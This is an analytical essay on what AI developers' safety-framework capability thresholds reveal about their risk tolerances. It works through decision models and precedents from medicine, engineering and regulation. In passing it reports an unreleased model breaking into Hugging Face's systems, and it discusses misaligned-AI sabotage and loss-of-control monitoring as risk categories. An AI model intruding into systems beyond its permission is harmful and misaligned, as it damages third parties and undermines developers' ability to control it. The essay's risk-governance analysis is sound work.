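# Inferring AI Developers' Risk Tolerances by Comparing Their Capability Thresholds

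## What a capability threshold and a risk tolerance are

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, usually called safety frameworks, for managing the worst harms those models could help to cause, such as biological weapons attacks, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each have one. Each framework centers on descriptions of what a model would have to be able to do before the company puts stronger protections around it. The companies set these thresholds at different levels, but the thresholds alone may not show how much danger each company is prepared to accept.

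For example, OpenAI and Google both set capability thresholds that cover biological weapons. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level when it can help "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create known biological or chemical threats. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches "CBRN uplift level 1" (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) when its help to people with low to medium resources results in additional expected harm "at severe scale".

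On the wording alone, OpenAI looks more cautious than Google. OpenAI acts as soon as a beginner could make the weapon with a model's help, whereas Google waits until that help increases expected severe harm. If a model could guide a chemistry student through making a known toxin, but everyone agreed that the resulting attacks would be small, OpenAI would have to add safeguards before releasing it and Google would not. Google therefore seems to accept a risk that OpenAI refuses.

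That conclusion is premature, because Google also has a lower threshold, added in April 2026, for models whose help could lead to CBRN attacks with "significant but not severe harm", and the toxin model might well meet it. OpenAI designed its High level to catch risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its staff might decide that a model useful only for small attacks is below High. The two companies could therefore treat the toxin model alike, or Google could even be the stricter of the two, contrary to what the wording suggests.

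### The basic terms

A *capability threshold* is a described level of model ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Google sets its main thresholds by identifying the foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, and then the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of those paths. The threshold concerns what the model can do without its safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, tests versions that almost never refuse a request on safety grounds, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model.

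*Risk tolerance* is the combination of likelihood and severity of harm that a company is willing to accept, where *severity* is the size of the harm in deaths, injuries or money. Stating a tolerance requires both, because a company may not treat all risks with the same expected harm alike. For example, a one-in-10,000 chance of an event that kills 1,000 people and a one-in-10-million chance of an event that kills a million both come to 0.1 expected deaths, but a company might accept the first and refuse the second. A full statement of tolerance would give the highest likelihood the company will accept for each size of harm. An *implied* risk tolerance is one that an outsider infers from a company's thresholds or decisions, rather than one the company states itself.

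*Uplift* is the extra ability a person gains from a model, and the *baseline* is the set of tools that person is assumed to have without it. OpenAI calls uplift "meaningful counterfactual assistance". The size of the uplift depends on the baseline. Suppose, to use more invented numbers, that 5 out of 100 untrained teams could produce some pathogen with textbooks and a search engine, and that 15 could if they also had a new model. The uplift over that baseline is ten teams in a hundred. But if the baseline also includes a rival company's older model, with which 13 teams could already succeed, the same new model adds only two.

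A *safeguard* is any measure meant to keep a capable model from causing harm. Google divides its safeguards into deployment mitigations and security mitigations. Deployment mitigations include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and verifying users. Security mitigations stop outsiders from stealing or altering the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

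Developers accept some risk on both sides of a capability threshold. Google considers the risk from a model acceptable as it stands if the model reaches none of its thresholds. If a model does reach one, Google assesses whether safeguards have reduced the residual risk to an acceptable level. One company could therefore set a high threshold but require very strict safeguards beyond it, while another sets a low threshold and accepts weak safeguards. Comparing only their thresholds would not show which company accepts more harm overall.

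*Marginal risk*, which is distinct from residual risk, is the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already pose. Google considers it when deciding whether a release is acceptable. It reasons that if a rival's public model is just as capable and has few protections, its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, but only under certain conditions, including a public acknowledgement and a promise to stay more protective than that developer.

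### Taking a threshold apart

Most thresholds have five parts: who the AI helps, what it helps them do, the baseline for comparison, the scale of harm, and the company's response. The two biological thresholds divide into these parts as follows.

| Part | OpenAI: High, biological and chemical | Google: CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is helped | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
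| To do what | Create known biological or chemical threats | Get further in "reference scenarios", which Google does not describe |
| Baseline | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | No generative AI |
| Scale of harm | None in the threshold itself; a general definition of severe harm stands behind it | "Severe scale", with no figure |
| Response | Misuse safeguards at OpenAI's High standard before outside release, and security controls at the same standard | A safety case before outside release, and a recommended security level of "2+" |

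(A safety case is a structured argument that a model's severe risks have come down to an acceptable level. Level 2+ builds on a scale of protection for model weights from RAND, a research organisation, and adds measures against insiders and well-funded criminals.)

The two thresholds don't appear to be points on a single scale, because OpenAI defines its novices by skill and Google defines its actors by resources. A biology graduate with no money and a rich group with no biologist would fall on different sides of the two descriptions. The baselines probably don't explain the difference between the thresholds. They are nearly the same, since few people in 2021 had a generative model that could help in a laboratory.

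For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. OpenAI measures the speed-up of its own researchers against what they could do in 2024. A later baseline already includes more help from existing tools, so a model has to be better before it counts as adding anything.

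A threshold's verbs deserve as much attention as its numbers. OpenAI's threshold requires only that novices "create" a threat, whereas Anthropic's row for already-known weapons describes people who create or obtain a weapon *and deploy it*. A threshold with an extra step would be reached later if everything else were equal. It seldom is, so the parts of each threshold need to be compared one at a time.

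Some thresholds omit a part, such as the people helped or the harm caused. When the hazard is AI that speeds up AI research, the people helped are the developer's own staff, or nobody if the model does the work alone. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is an impact equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineering assistant. That description gives no death toll, so an analyst who wants one has to supply the chain of events that leads from faster research to harm.

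Anthropic moves further away from thresholds based only on ability. It labels the relevant column of its table "Capability or usage threshold". The row on misaligned systems (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model could cross that threshold without becoming more capable, because its owners gave it more of the work.

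### The four frameworks and their versions

The last document in the set is Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose first edition was called the Frontier AI Framework. Companies revise these documents often, so anyone comparing them has to state which versions they use.

| Company | Version and date | Main hazards covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, effective July 8, 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research |
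| OpenAI | 2, April 15, 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 17, 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| Meta | 2, April 2026 | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control |

Anthropic updates its framework most often. Version 3.4 is the ninth since September 2023 and the fifth since February 2026. Some of the changes are minor, but in May the company revised the threshold for novel weapons itself, as Anthropic (2026) records on its page of past versions. At that pace, another version may appear at any time. Google and Meta each promise a review at least once a year.

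OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the four. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company announced on August 18, 2026, that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's most dangerous levels. The announcement came after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, the higher of the framework's two. But in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, the company placed its model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity under the existing framework.

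OpenAI was still working on the replacement at the end of September. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offers early guidelines and mentions that a framework to codify them is under way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI seems not to have published a successor to version 2 by the start of December, so version 2 is still the text to compare. The comparison needs care because the company's practice has moved beyond what it wrote in 2025.

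Two of the companies also keep separate documents for legal purposes, which do not replace their main frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and stated that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Anthropic addresses statutory definitions of catastrophic risk, such as California's, in compliance frameworks outside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

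### The ladder each company uses

A framework needs some way to rank its thresholds, and the four companies have built quite different ladders.

OpenAI defines two capability levels for each hazard, High and Critical. A model is High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when it brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model, but for a Critical model it must have them during development, whether or not it ever plans a release. In Version 2, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" labels because they had played no part in its work.

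Google's main capability threshold is the Critical Capability Level (for example, CBRN uplift level 1), the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For some hazards only, Google has a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, which covers harm that is significant but not severe. Both levels require an assessment of residual risk, but only the Critical level requires a safety case. Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its Critical levels to catch models that might reach those levels between rounds of testing.

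Meta starts with a list of catastrophic outcomes, works out "threat scenarios" that could cause them, and rates a model by how much it would add to any of those scenarios. A model is *moderate or lower* if it could not "substantially contribute" to a scenario, and *high* if releasing it could. It is *critical* if merely continuing to develop it could make such a contribution, or if its release could uniquely enable a scenario and no safeguard can deal with the risk in the planned setting. Meta also applies these ratings to residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, and will release a high or critical model only once safeguards have reduced its risk to that of a moderate or lower one.

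Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy ranked protections by AI Safety Level, and the company still uses that label for the "ASL-3 protections" it applies. Since version 3.0, the policy has instead used a table with a row for each threshold. Each row lists the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do, and the more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following alone. Anyone inferring Anthropic's own risk tolerance has to start from the company's plans, because the industry recommendations describe what Anthropic would like to see happen.

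Google, OpenAI and Meta use the word "critical" differently. Google uses it as the standard term for the level at which severe harm becomes a concern. OpenAI uses it for an unprecedented kind of threat, and Meta for a model that is dangerous even to keep developing or that no safeguard can make safe to release. Google's Critical level roughly corresponds to OpenAI's High level.

A company may act before it has proof that a model has reached a threshold. The *trigger point* is where it starts to treat the threshold as reached in practice. Meta, for example, gives a model a provisional high rating for cyber risk once it does well enough on a set of simple hacking exercises, and holds back its release until harder tests settle the rating. A *declared crossing* is a public statement that a model has reached a threshold, or that the company cannot rule this out. OpenAI's announcement about Astra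 in September was a declared crossing, and so was its earlier assessment that the model *might* reach Critical.

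## How to work back from a decision rule to a risk tolerance

To infer a company's risk tolerance from its capability threshold, an analyst has to assume a rule for how the company decides when to act. The company might have a ceiling on the expected harm it will accept, or it might add safeguards once the harm they prevent outweighs their cost. Real decisions probably combine both rules with legal advice and worries about reputation, but each rule is simple enough that the analyst can work back from the threshold to a risk tolerance.

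### A ceiling on expected harm

Let *c* stand for the capability of an AI model, *p(c)* for the yearly probability that it causes some severe harm if the company releases it without extra safeguards, and *L* for the loss if that harm happens. (To keep things simple, *p(c)* counts only harm that would not have happened without the AI.) Multiplying the two gives the expected loss per year. In the ceiling model, the company acts once

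*p(c) × L > R*

where *R* is its risk tolerance in dollars per year. If more capable AI is more dangerous, the expected loss climbs with *c* until it meets *R*. At the trigger point the two sides are equal, so an analyst who knew *p* and *L* there would also know *R*. For example, if a company adds safeguards when it believes that the AI has a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, its tolerance is $50 million a year.

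A single figure for *R* is a simplification, since a company may want a lower ceiling for the largest disasters.

The ceiling *R* also applies once safeguards are in place. If they remove a share *e* of the risk, the residual risk, (1 − *e*) × *p(c)* × *L*, must stay below *R*. With safeguards that remove 90% of the risk, *p* could rise to ten times its value at the trigger before the company needed stronger ones. Google's test of residual risk is fairly close to this model.

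### Weighing harm against the cost of safeguards

In the cost model there is no fixed ceiling. The company compares the harm that safeguards would prevent with *C*, their yearly cost, which includes engineers' time and the customers who leave because the AI refuses legitimate requests. It acts once

*e × p(c) × L ≥ C*

and so at the trigger *p × L = C/e*.

A hypothetical company has safeguards that cost $50 million a year and remove 90% of the risk. It adopts them when the expected loss reaches $50 million divided by 0.9, or about $56 million a year. If the disaster its staff have in mind would cost $100 billion, the probability at that trigger is about 0.056% a year, or 1 in 1,800. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the probability is 1 in 18,000. So even an analyst who knew exactly what the safeguards cost would need to know which disaster the staff had in mind to infer the company's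 risk tolerance.

*C/e* plays the same role as *R* in the ceiling model, but it can change for reasons unrelated to how much the company cares about victims. If a new monitoring tool cuts the cost of the safeguards to $5 million, the company acts at an expected loss of $5.6 million and looks ten times more cautious to outsiders. If the safeguards instead turn out to remove only 45% of the risk, the company waits until the expected loss is $111 million, because less effective safeguards are worth their cost only when the expected loss is larger.

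The two models also differ when safeguards are very expensive. Under a ceiling, the company has to either pay for them or not release the AI, while in the cost model it may release the AI without them.

Most of the loss from an AI-assisted attack would fall on other people, and a company may not count their losses in full. Let *v* be the weight it gives to a dollar of other people's losses compared with a dollar of its own. The rule becomes *e × v × p(c) × L ≥ C*. If the invented company sets *v* at 0.1, perhaps because it expects to pay only a tenth of the damages, it waits until the expected loss is about $556 million a year.

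### Why one trigger cannot settle the question

Suppose two companies both follow the ceiling model, with the same tolerance of $50 million a year and the same $100 billion disaster in mind. Each will therefore act when it believes the yearly probability of that disaster has reached 0.05%. They score their AI on the same test of dangerous skills, from 0 to 100, and both think the probability doubles with every ten points. But Company A believes the probability is 0.0125% at a score of 40, while Company B, whose biologists consider laboratory work more difficult, believes it is a quarter of that.

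Companies A and B accept the same expected loss, $50 million a year, but disagree about biology. Company A believes the probability reaches 0.05% at a score of 60, while Company B believes it does so at 80. An outsider who shared Company A's beliefs would put the probability at a score of 80 at 0.2%, and would wrongly conclude that Company B accepts an expected loss of $200 million a year, four times as much as Company A.

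Comparing triggers can also make companies with different risk tolerances look equally cautious. If Company B had set its trigger at 60, like Company A, it would be acting at a probability that it believed to be only 0.0125%, so its tolerance would be $12.5 million, a quarter of Company A's.

This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Write *c\** for the capability at which an analyst sees a company act. In the ceiling model, *R = p(c\*) × L*, where *p(c\*)* is whatever the company believes. The analyst observes *c\** and nothing else. Any probability above zero and up to one fits the observation equally well, and each gives a different *R*, so the trigger is compatible with every tolerance from almost nothing up to the entire loss. In the cost model the analyst has one equation,

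*e × v × p(c\*) × L = C*

and five unknowns. Three of them are beliefs (*e*, *p* and *L*), one is a value (*v*) and one is a cost (*C*). Economists call this a failure of *identification*: the evidence leaves several values of the unknown quantity equally possible, and observing the same trigger more precisely doesn't help.

The table below gives four invented companies that all add safeguards at the same score on the same test. In each case the safeguards remove 90% of the risk.

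| Company | Believed yearly probability at the trigger | Loss | Weight on others' losses | Yearly cost of safeguards | Expected loss accepted per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company from the worked example | 0.056% | $100 billion | 1 | $50 million | $56 million |
| More pessimistic, but cares less | 0.56% | $100 billion | 0.1 | $50 million | $556 million |
| Fears a larger disaster | 0.0056% | $1 trillion | 1 | $50 million | $56 million |
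| More optimistic, with cheaper safeguards | 0.0056% | $100 billion | 1 | $5 million | $5.6 million |

The expected losses that these companies accept differ by a factor of a hundred, and nothing in their thresholds would show it.

Watching a company over time can help if most of the unknowns stay the same. Suppose the cost of safeguards halves and the trigger moves from a score of 60 to 50. In the cost model, the company must believe that the probability at 50 is half of what it is at 60. The analyst now knows how steeply the company thinks the probability rises between those scores, but not how high the company thinks it is. The shift is also evidence that the company weighs costs, because a change in cost wouldn't move the trigger in the ceiling model.

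In practice, companies release AI models one at a time, with gaps in ability between them, so an analyst rarely sees the exact trigger. Each release gives only an upper or a lower limit on it. If Company A released one model without extra safeguards at a score of 55 and the next with them at 70, its trigger could be anywhere between those scores. Given Company A's own beliefs, its tolerance is then between $35 million and $100 million a year.

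Some companies act before they are sure that a model has reached a threshold, which also makes their risk tolerance harder to infer. Suppose a company acts when it thinks there is a 10% chance that its AI has a skill that would bring a 0.5% yearly probability of disaster, and that the AI is otherwise harmless. The company is then acting on a yearly probability of 0.05%. An analyst who assumed that the model had definitely reached the threshold would use 0.5% and overestimate the company's risk tolerance by a factor of ten.

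To get further, the analyst needs information about beliefs and costs from a source other than the trigger. People in other fields have attempted the same inference for decades, and their results have varied widely, in large part because only some of them had that information.

### Fields that can measure the probabilities

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for the probability of illness. Doctors withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without further testing above the upper one. Between the two, they run a test and follow the result. The lower threshold depends partly on how reliable and how risky the test is. For the same reason, an AI company's decision to run more evaluations would reveal less about its risk tolerance than its decision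 to add safeguards.

When no further test is available, the two thresholds collapse into one. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the formula as

*P = 1 / (1 + B/H)*

where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the treatment does a sick person nine times as much good as it does a healthy person harm, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 10%.

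They also break the benefit into its parts. The threshold is then *p = C/(e × L)*, where *C* is the harm done by the treatment multiplied by the weight the patient puts on that harm, *e* is the share of the disease's harm that the treatment prevents, and *L* is the harm of the disease. This is the cost model with its terms renamed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease gravely injures 20% of the people who have it, and that a drug prevents half of those injuries but causes serious bleeding in 1% of the patients who take it. A patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as the injury should take the drug if the probability of disease is above 10%, while one who thinks a bleed is twice as bad should wait until it is above 20%. Clinical trials can supply the figures for bleeding and for the drug's effect. So if a well-informed patient takes the drug only when the probability is above 20%,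 the main remaining explanation is the patient's values. An observer without trial data couldn't tell this patient from one who weighed the two harms equally but believed that the drug caused twice as many bleeds.

Even with good data, the calculated thresholds have often looked implausibly far from the ones that doctors seem to use. Djulbegovic and colleagues think that part of the gap comes from misapplying the formula. For some conditions, such as a second blood clot, the event being diagnosed is also the harm, so the formula counts it twice, once as the probability of disease and once as the damage. They suggest assuming that the underlying disease is certain and setting the threshold on the risk of the harmful event. With the invented numbers above, that threshold is 2%. A doctor who compared the risk of the event with the 10% figure would not give the drug to some people who ought to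 have it.

An analyst of AI frameworks could easily make the same mistake. Google's CBRN threshold already refers to *expected* harm, so its definition includes some judgement of likelihood. An analyst who multiplies the harm by a separate guess at how often such an ability leads to an attack may discount the risk twice.

Some medical researchers have worked backwards from decisions, as an analyst of AI companies has to. In *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, Boland and Lehmann (2010) estimated thresholds from the treatments physicians recommended, because physicians are poor at estimating the probabilities the threshold method needs. They had in mind cases such as ocular hypertension, a raised pressure in the eye for which a large trial had identified new risk factors. Their method avoids asking physicians for probabilities,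 but the resulting threshold reflects both how much risk a physician tolerates and how high they believe the risk is. A doctor who treats late may be relaxed about the disease or may underestimate the patient's risk.

Researchers on tuberculosis have tried to separate physicians' beliefs about probabilities from the other influences on their decisions. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, a review, found only five relevant studies. Two of them obtained thresholds from physicians' intuition, from a calculation with the physicians' own probabilities, and from a calculation with published probabilities. If the two calculated thresholds disagree, the physicians' beliefs are inaccurate. If the intuitive threshold differs from the one calculated with the physicians' own probabilities, something other than their beliefs is driving the decision. An analyst could make the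 same comparisons for an AI company that disclosed its own probability estimates.

The inferred tolerance also depends on which rule the decision-maker follows. *How do physicians decide to treat* presented 41 physicians with written cases of pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) and acute myeloid leukemia. Fewer chose to treat as the benefit of treatment shrank relative to its harm, which any threshold model predicts. But a rule based on avoiding regret fitted their choices slightly better than one based on expected benefit. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than an exact figure calculated from one assumed rule.

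Structural engineers have had more success working back from a rule to the risk it accepts. In the 1970s, when they began to write building codes in terms of probability, they had no agreed figure for an acceptable chance of failure. So they took beams and columns that only just satisfied the existing codes and calculated how likely those were to fail. Their measure was the *reliability index*, the average margin between strength and load divided by the standard deviation of that margin (a measure of how much it varies). Suppose a beam's strength averages 160 units, the heaviest load in its lifetime averages 100, and the standard deviation of the margin is 20. The index is 60 divided by 20, or 3. If the margin follows a bell curve, the load will exceed the strength in about 1 beam in 740.

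American engineers found indices of around 3 for the ordinary weight of buildings, occupants and snow, and lower ones for wind and earthquakes. They then used figures like these as targets for the new codes. They could do this because laboratories had measured the strength of steel and concrete, and weather stations had recorded snow and wind. They also didn't need to know why earlier committees had chosen the existing level of safety, because they only wanted to carry it into the new codes.

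The index wouldn't have helped much if they had wanted to know. The figure for earthquakes might be lower because people tolerate earthquake deaths more readily, or only because building against earthquakes costs more. The probabilities are also somewhat artificial because they leave out mistakes in design and construction, which cause many actual collapses.

### Fields where nobody recorded the beliefs

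The best-known attempt to infer a whole society's risk tolerance is the engineer Chauncey Starr's *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969). Starr reasoned that society had reached acceptable balances between the benefits and harms of technology through trial, error and correction. If so, the accident records of widely used technologies would show how much risk people accept for a given benefit.

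Starr compared the death rates from activities such as driving, flying and mining with estimates of what people gained from them. People seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The risk they would accept rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make a risk eight times as large acceptable. The death rate from disease also seemed to serve as a yardstick for how much other risk people would accept.

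When Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalyzed the same data in *Revealed Preferences*, the patterns largely disappeared. Part of Starr's evidence for the cubic relationship was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more. But miners would earn something even in a perfectly safe job, and after Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for basic work, the relationship between risk and pay became essentially a straight line. They also noted that larger coal mines generally paid better than smaller ones and had fewer accidents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that wages compensate for danger.

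The curves for other activities were no more reliable. For voluntary risks, the best fit to Starr's figures was a power of 1.8, well below a cube. For involuntary risks, it was about the sixth power, but that curve rested on only three points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electricity. Starr had included a fourth, natural hazards, but it did not belong on the graph because natural hazards bring no benefit. The two curves crossed, so no single number such as 1,000 could describe the gap between them. The electricity point was also very uncertain, because Starr had put the benefit at about $1,000 per person a year, whereas another reasonable method gave about $100.

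Otway and Cohen did not claim that their curves were correct. With so few points, moving any one of them changes the result. An analyst of AI frameworks has similarly little data, with four companies and a handful of thresholds each.

A deeper problem would have remained even with better accident data. People accept or refuse a risk according to how large they think it is, but accident records show how large it actually was. If drivers in the 1920s believed that cars were much safer than they were, the death rate on the roads overstates the danger they were willing to accept. As with Company B, the record gives the outcome of a decision without the belief behind it.

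Taking part in an activity also doesn't show that a person finds its risks acceptable. Otway and Cohen point out that Americans' participation in driving rose about sevenfold while their disposable incomes rose about fourfold. They may have bought cars because they could now afford them, whatever they thought of the risk. When psychologists later asked people directly about 30 activities and technologies, the respondents generally thought the current risks were too high.

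Another way to look for a risk tolerance is to examine how much money societies spend to avoid deaths. If a regulator requires a filter that costs $10 million for each year of life it saves, the regulator seems to value a year of life at $10 million or more. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected published estimates for 587 interventions in the United States and adjusted them to common definitions where they could. Some interventions saved more resources than they used, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical interventions, $48,000 for reducing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins.

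It is hard to believe that anyone values a year of life threatened by a toxin nearly 150 times as much as one threatened by a treatable disease, as the ratio literally implies. A regulator may have overestimated the toxin's danger, in which case the filter looked far cheaper per life saved when the regulator chose it. Or a law may have required the agency to act whatever the cost. We can't tell from the ratio alone which explanation is right.

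Some of the ratios may not reflect a decision, because Tengs and colleagues counted any strategy that reduces the probability of premature death, whether or not anyone adopted it. Adopting a measure suggests that somebody valued a year of life at no less than the measure's cost per year saved, while rejecting it suggests they valued it at no more. Pooling adopted and rejected measures therefore gives a good picture of what it costs to save a year of life, but a poor one of how much people valued that year.

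The spread is still useful because it shows how inconsistently a society spends its money. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a summary of work on health priorities, reports a study of 185 American interventions that together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life, or about $36,000 per year of life saved. The study found that moving the same money to more cost-effective interventions could have doubled the number of years saved. That conclusion depends on estimates of costs and effects, not on what the original decision-makers believed. Similarly, an analyst might use a common estimate of the dangers to show that one AI company's thresholds for biology and cyberattack are inconsistent with each other, without knowing which of them reflects the risk the company accepts.

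All of these precedents assume that there is a stable tolerance to find, which laboratory experiments give some reason to doubt. In *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, 198 people completed four widely used tasks for measuring attitudes to risk, and the researchers calculated the range of attitudes that would explain each person's choices in each task. For the average participant, the ranges from two different tasks overlapped less than half the time. The variation was about what would be expected from random choices. A company with a written policy and several layers of review may well be more consistent than individuals in an experiment. But if it isn't, a tolerance inferred from its biological threshold would be little guide to the risk it accepts from cyberattacks.

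## Comparing the harm and the tolerance each company states outright

All four companies describe the harms they want to prevent, but only OpenAI gives a general figure for the size of those harms. None appears to publish a probability of harm it would accept.

### How large a harm each company means

OpenAI defines severe harm as at least thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It set the threshold this high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and it relies on its other safety measures for smaller harms. An attack that killed 300 people would fall below this threshold, although OpenAI would presumably still try to prevent it.

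The figure is a minimum. At the Critical level for biology, OpenAI is concerned about new pathogens that could cause millions of deaths, so the harms its biological thresholds address vary in severity by a factor of about a thousand.

Anthropic gives no general number and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It is more specific about novel chemical and biological weapons, by which it means weapons whose consequences could be comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Official counts attribute about seven million deaths to that pandemic, and estimates that include uncounted deaths are much higher.

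Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have similar harms in mind for novel weapons. Anthropic compares the harm to COVID-19, and OpenAI's description of novel pathogens also refers to millions of deaths. COVID-19's seven million deaths are more than a thousand times the lower end of OpenAI's definition, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic worries only about much larger disasters, because its comparison applies only to novel weapons. For weapons that already exist, Anthropic refers only to "catastrophic damages".

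Anthropic's description of sabotage by misaligned AI is harder to convert into a severity estimate, because part of the harm is itself a probability. The company is concerned about sabotage that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. If such sabotage had a 1-in-100 chance of happening and added five percentage points to the odds of catastrophe, the added risk would be 1 in 2,000. Anthropic doesn't say how large an increase it considers substantial, so an analyst has to guess both that number and the chance of sabotage.

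Google's framework is even less specific, because it refers to "severe" and "significant" harm without defining either. Severe harm is clearly worse, but an attack that killed 300 people could belong in either category.

Meta lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, each of which must have "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". The three cyber outcomes involve large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss", and one of them could result from an attack that holds a company to ransom or steals its most valuable intellectual property. Such an attack might cost one company a few hundred million dollars, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI means by severe economic damage, but a loss that small would probably not meet Meta's requirement that the effects be devastating. Meta's threshold for financial loss could be almost anywhere between that amount and OpenAI's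 threshold.

The three chemical and biological outcomes involve weapons of "medium" or "high" impact, again without figures. For loss of control, Meta lists two failures: losing the ability to evaluate an AI's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. It assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if an AI system stopped performing as intended. This approach gives analysts no death toll or financial loss to use, though it may be a sensible way to decide what to test.

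OpenAI and Meta consider the speed of a harm as well as its size. Both focus on harms that people would feel immediately or could not feasibly remedy, and OpenAI notes that its criteria are partly based on Meta's earlier framework. A harm that killed thousands of people over a decade, but that governments could stop halfway, might not qualify under either framework. Meta deals with gradual harms through other safety processes, so their absence from its framework doesn't mean it accepts them.

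### Why the legal definition does not make them equal

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, gives the large developers a common definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the act, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. (The statute also counts serious injuries toward the 50.)

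OpenAI's own definition sets a much higher threshold. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, it requires 40 times the law's number of casualties or 200 times its financial damage. Dividing the dollar figure by the number of casualties gives $20 million per person in the California definition and $100 million in OpenAI's. The drafters may not have intended either rate, but an analyst who wants to express every loss in dollars has to choose one.

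The law sets the minimum harm a company has to address, but a company can use another definition in its own policy, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do. For example, an attack that killed 300 people would be covered by the law but would fall below OpenAI's definition of severe harm and far short of COVID-19, which Anthropic uses as its comparison for novel weapons.

OpenAI's two documents also show that a severity figure can be only loosely connected to a capability threshold. In the legal document, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for cyberattack, CBRN weapons and loss of control. Tier 2 for chemical and biological weapons repeats the High threshold of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, and Tier 3 repeats the Critical one. The minimum harm differs by a factor of 40 between the documents, but the required capabilities are the same.

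OpenAI may have reasoned that a model good enough to help a novice make a weapon could lead to an attack of either size, or it may have reused its existing thresholds because they were convenient. Either way, an analyst can't assume that OpenAI derived the threshold from the severity figure beside it. Multiplying the same probability of attack by 50 deaths and then by 2,000 would give two tolerances 40 times apart for the same company and threshold.

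Even if every company adopted the law's definition, the law wouldn't set a risk tolerance, because the definition doesn't include a probability. It refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk, and two companies could easily disagree about whether a 1-in-10,000 chance is material.

### Whether anyone states a tolerated probability

OpenAI comes closest to saying it has the numbers an analyst needs. In its legal document, it says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also requires residual risk to stay within "acceptable levels", with a safety margin. But it doesn't give the estimates, the levels or the size of the margin. The estimates might be precise percentages or broad categories such as "low" and "high".

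Meta also refers to "acceptable levels" of catastrophic risk without giving a figure. Anthropic recommends that the industry keep such risks "reliably low", and plans to explain in its own risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. A company that weighs risks against benefits may not have a single tolerated probability. It could accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster from a model that greatly speeds up medical research, but refuse the same chance from a model that only writes better advertisements.

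When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, it said its new monitoring for dangerous activity adds roughly 20% to the computing needed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the cost model, this figure would help an analyst estimate what the safeguards cost, but not how likely OpenAI thinks a disaster is or how much weight it gives to other people's losses.

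The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, scored the companies' stated tolerances in the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. The overall score is the average of three criteria: whether the company defined its tolerance in words for most risks, whether it gave probabilities for at least some scenarios, and whether it gave numbers for both severity and probability.

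| Company | Defined in words | Partly in numbers | Fully in numbers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
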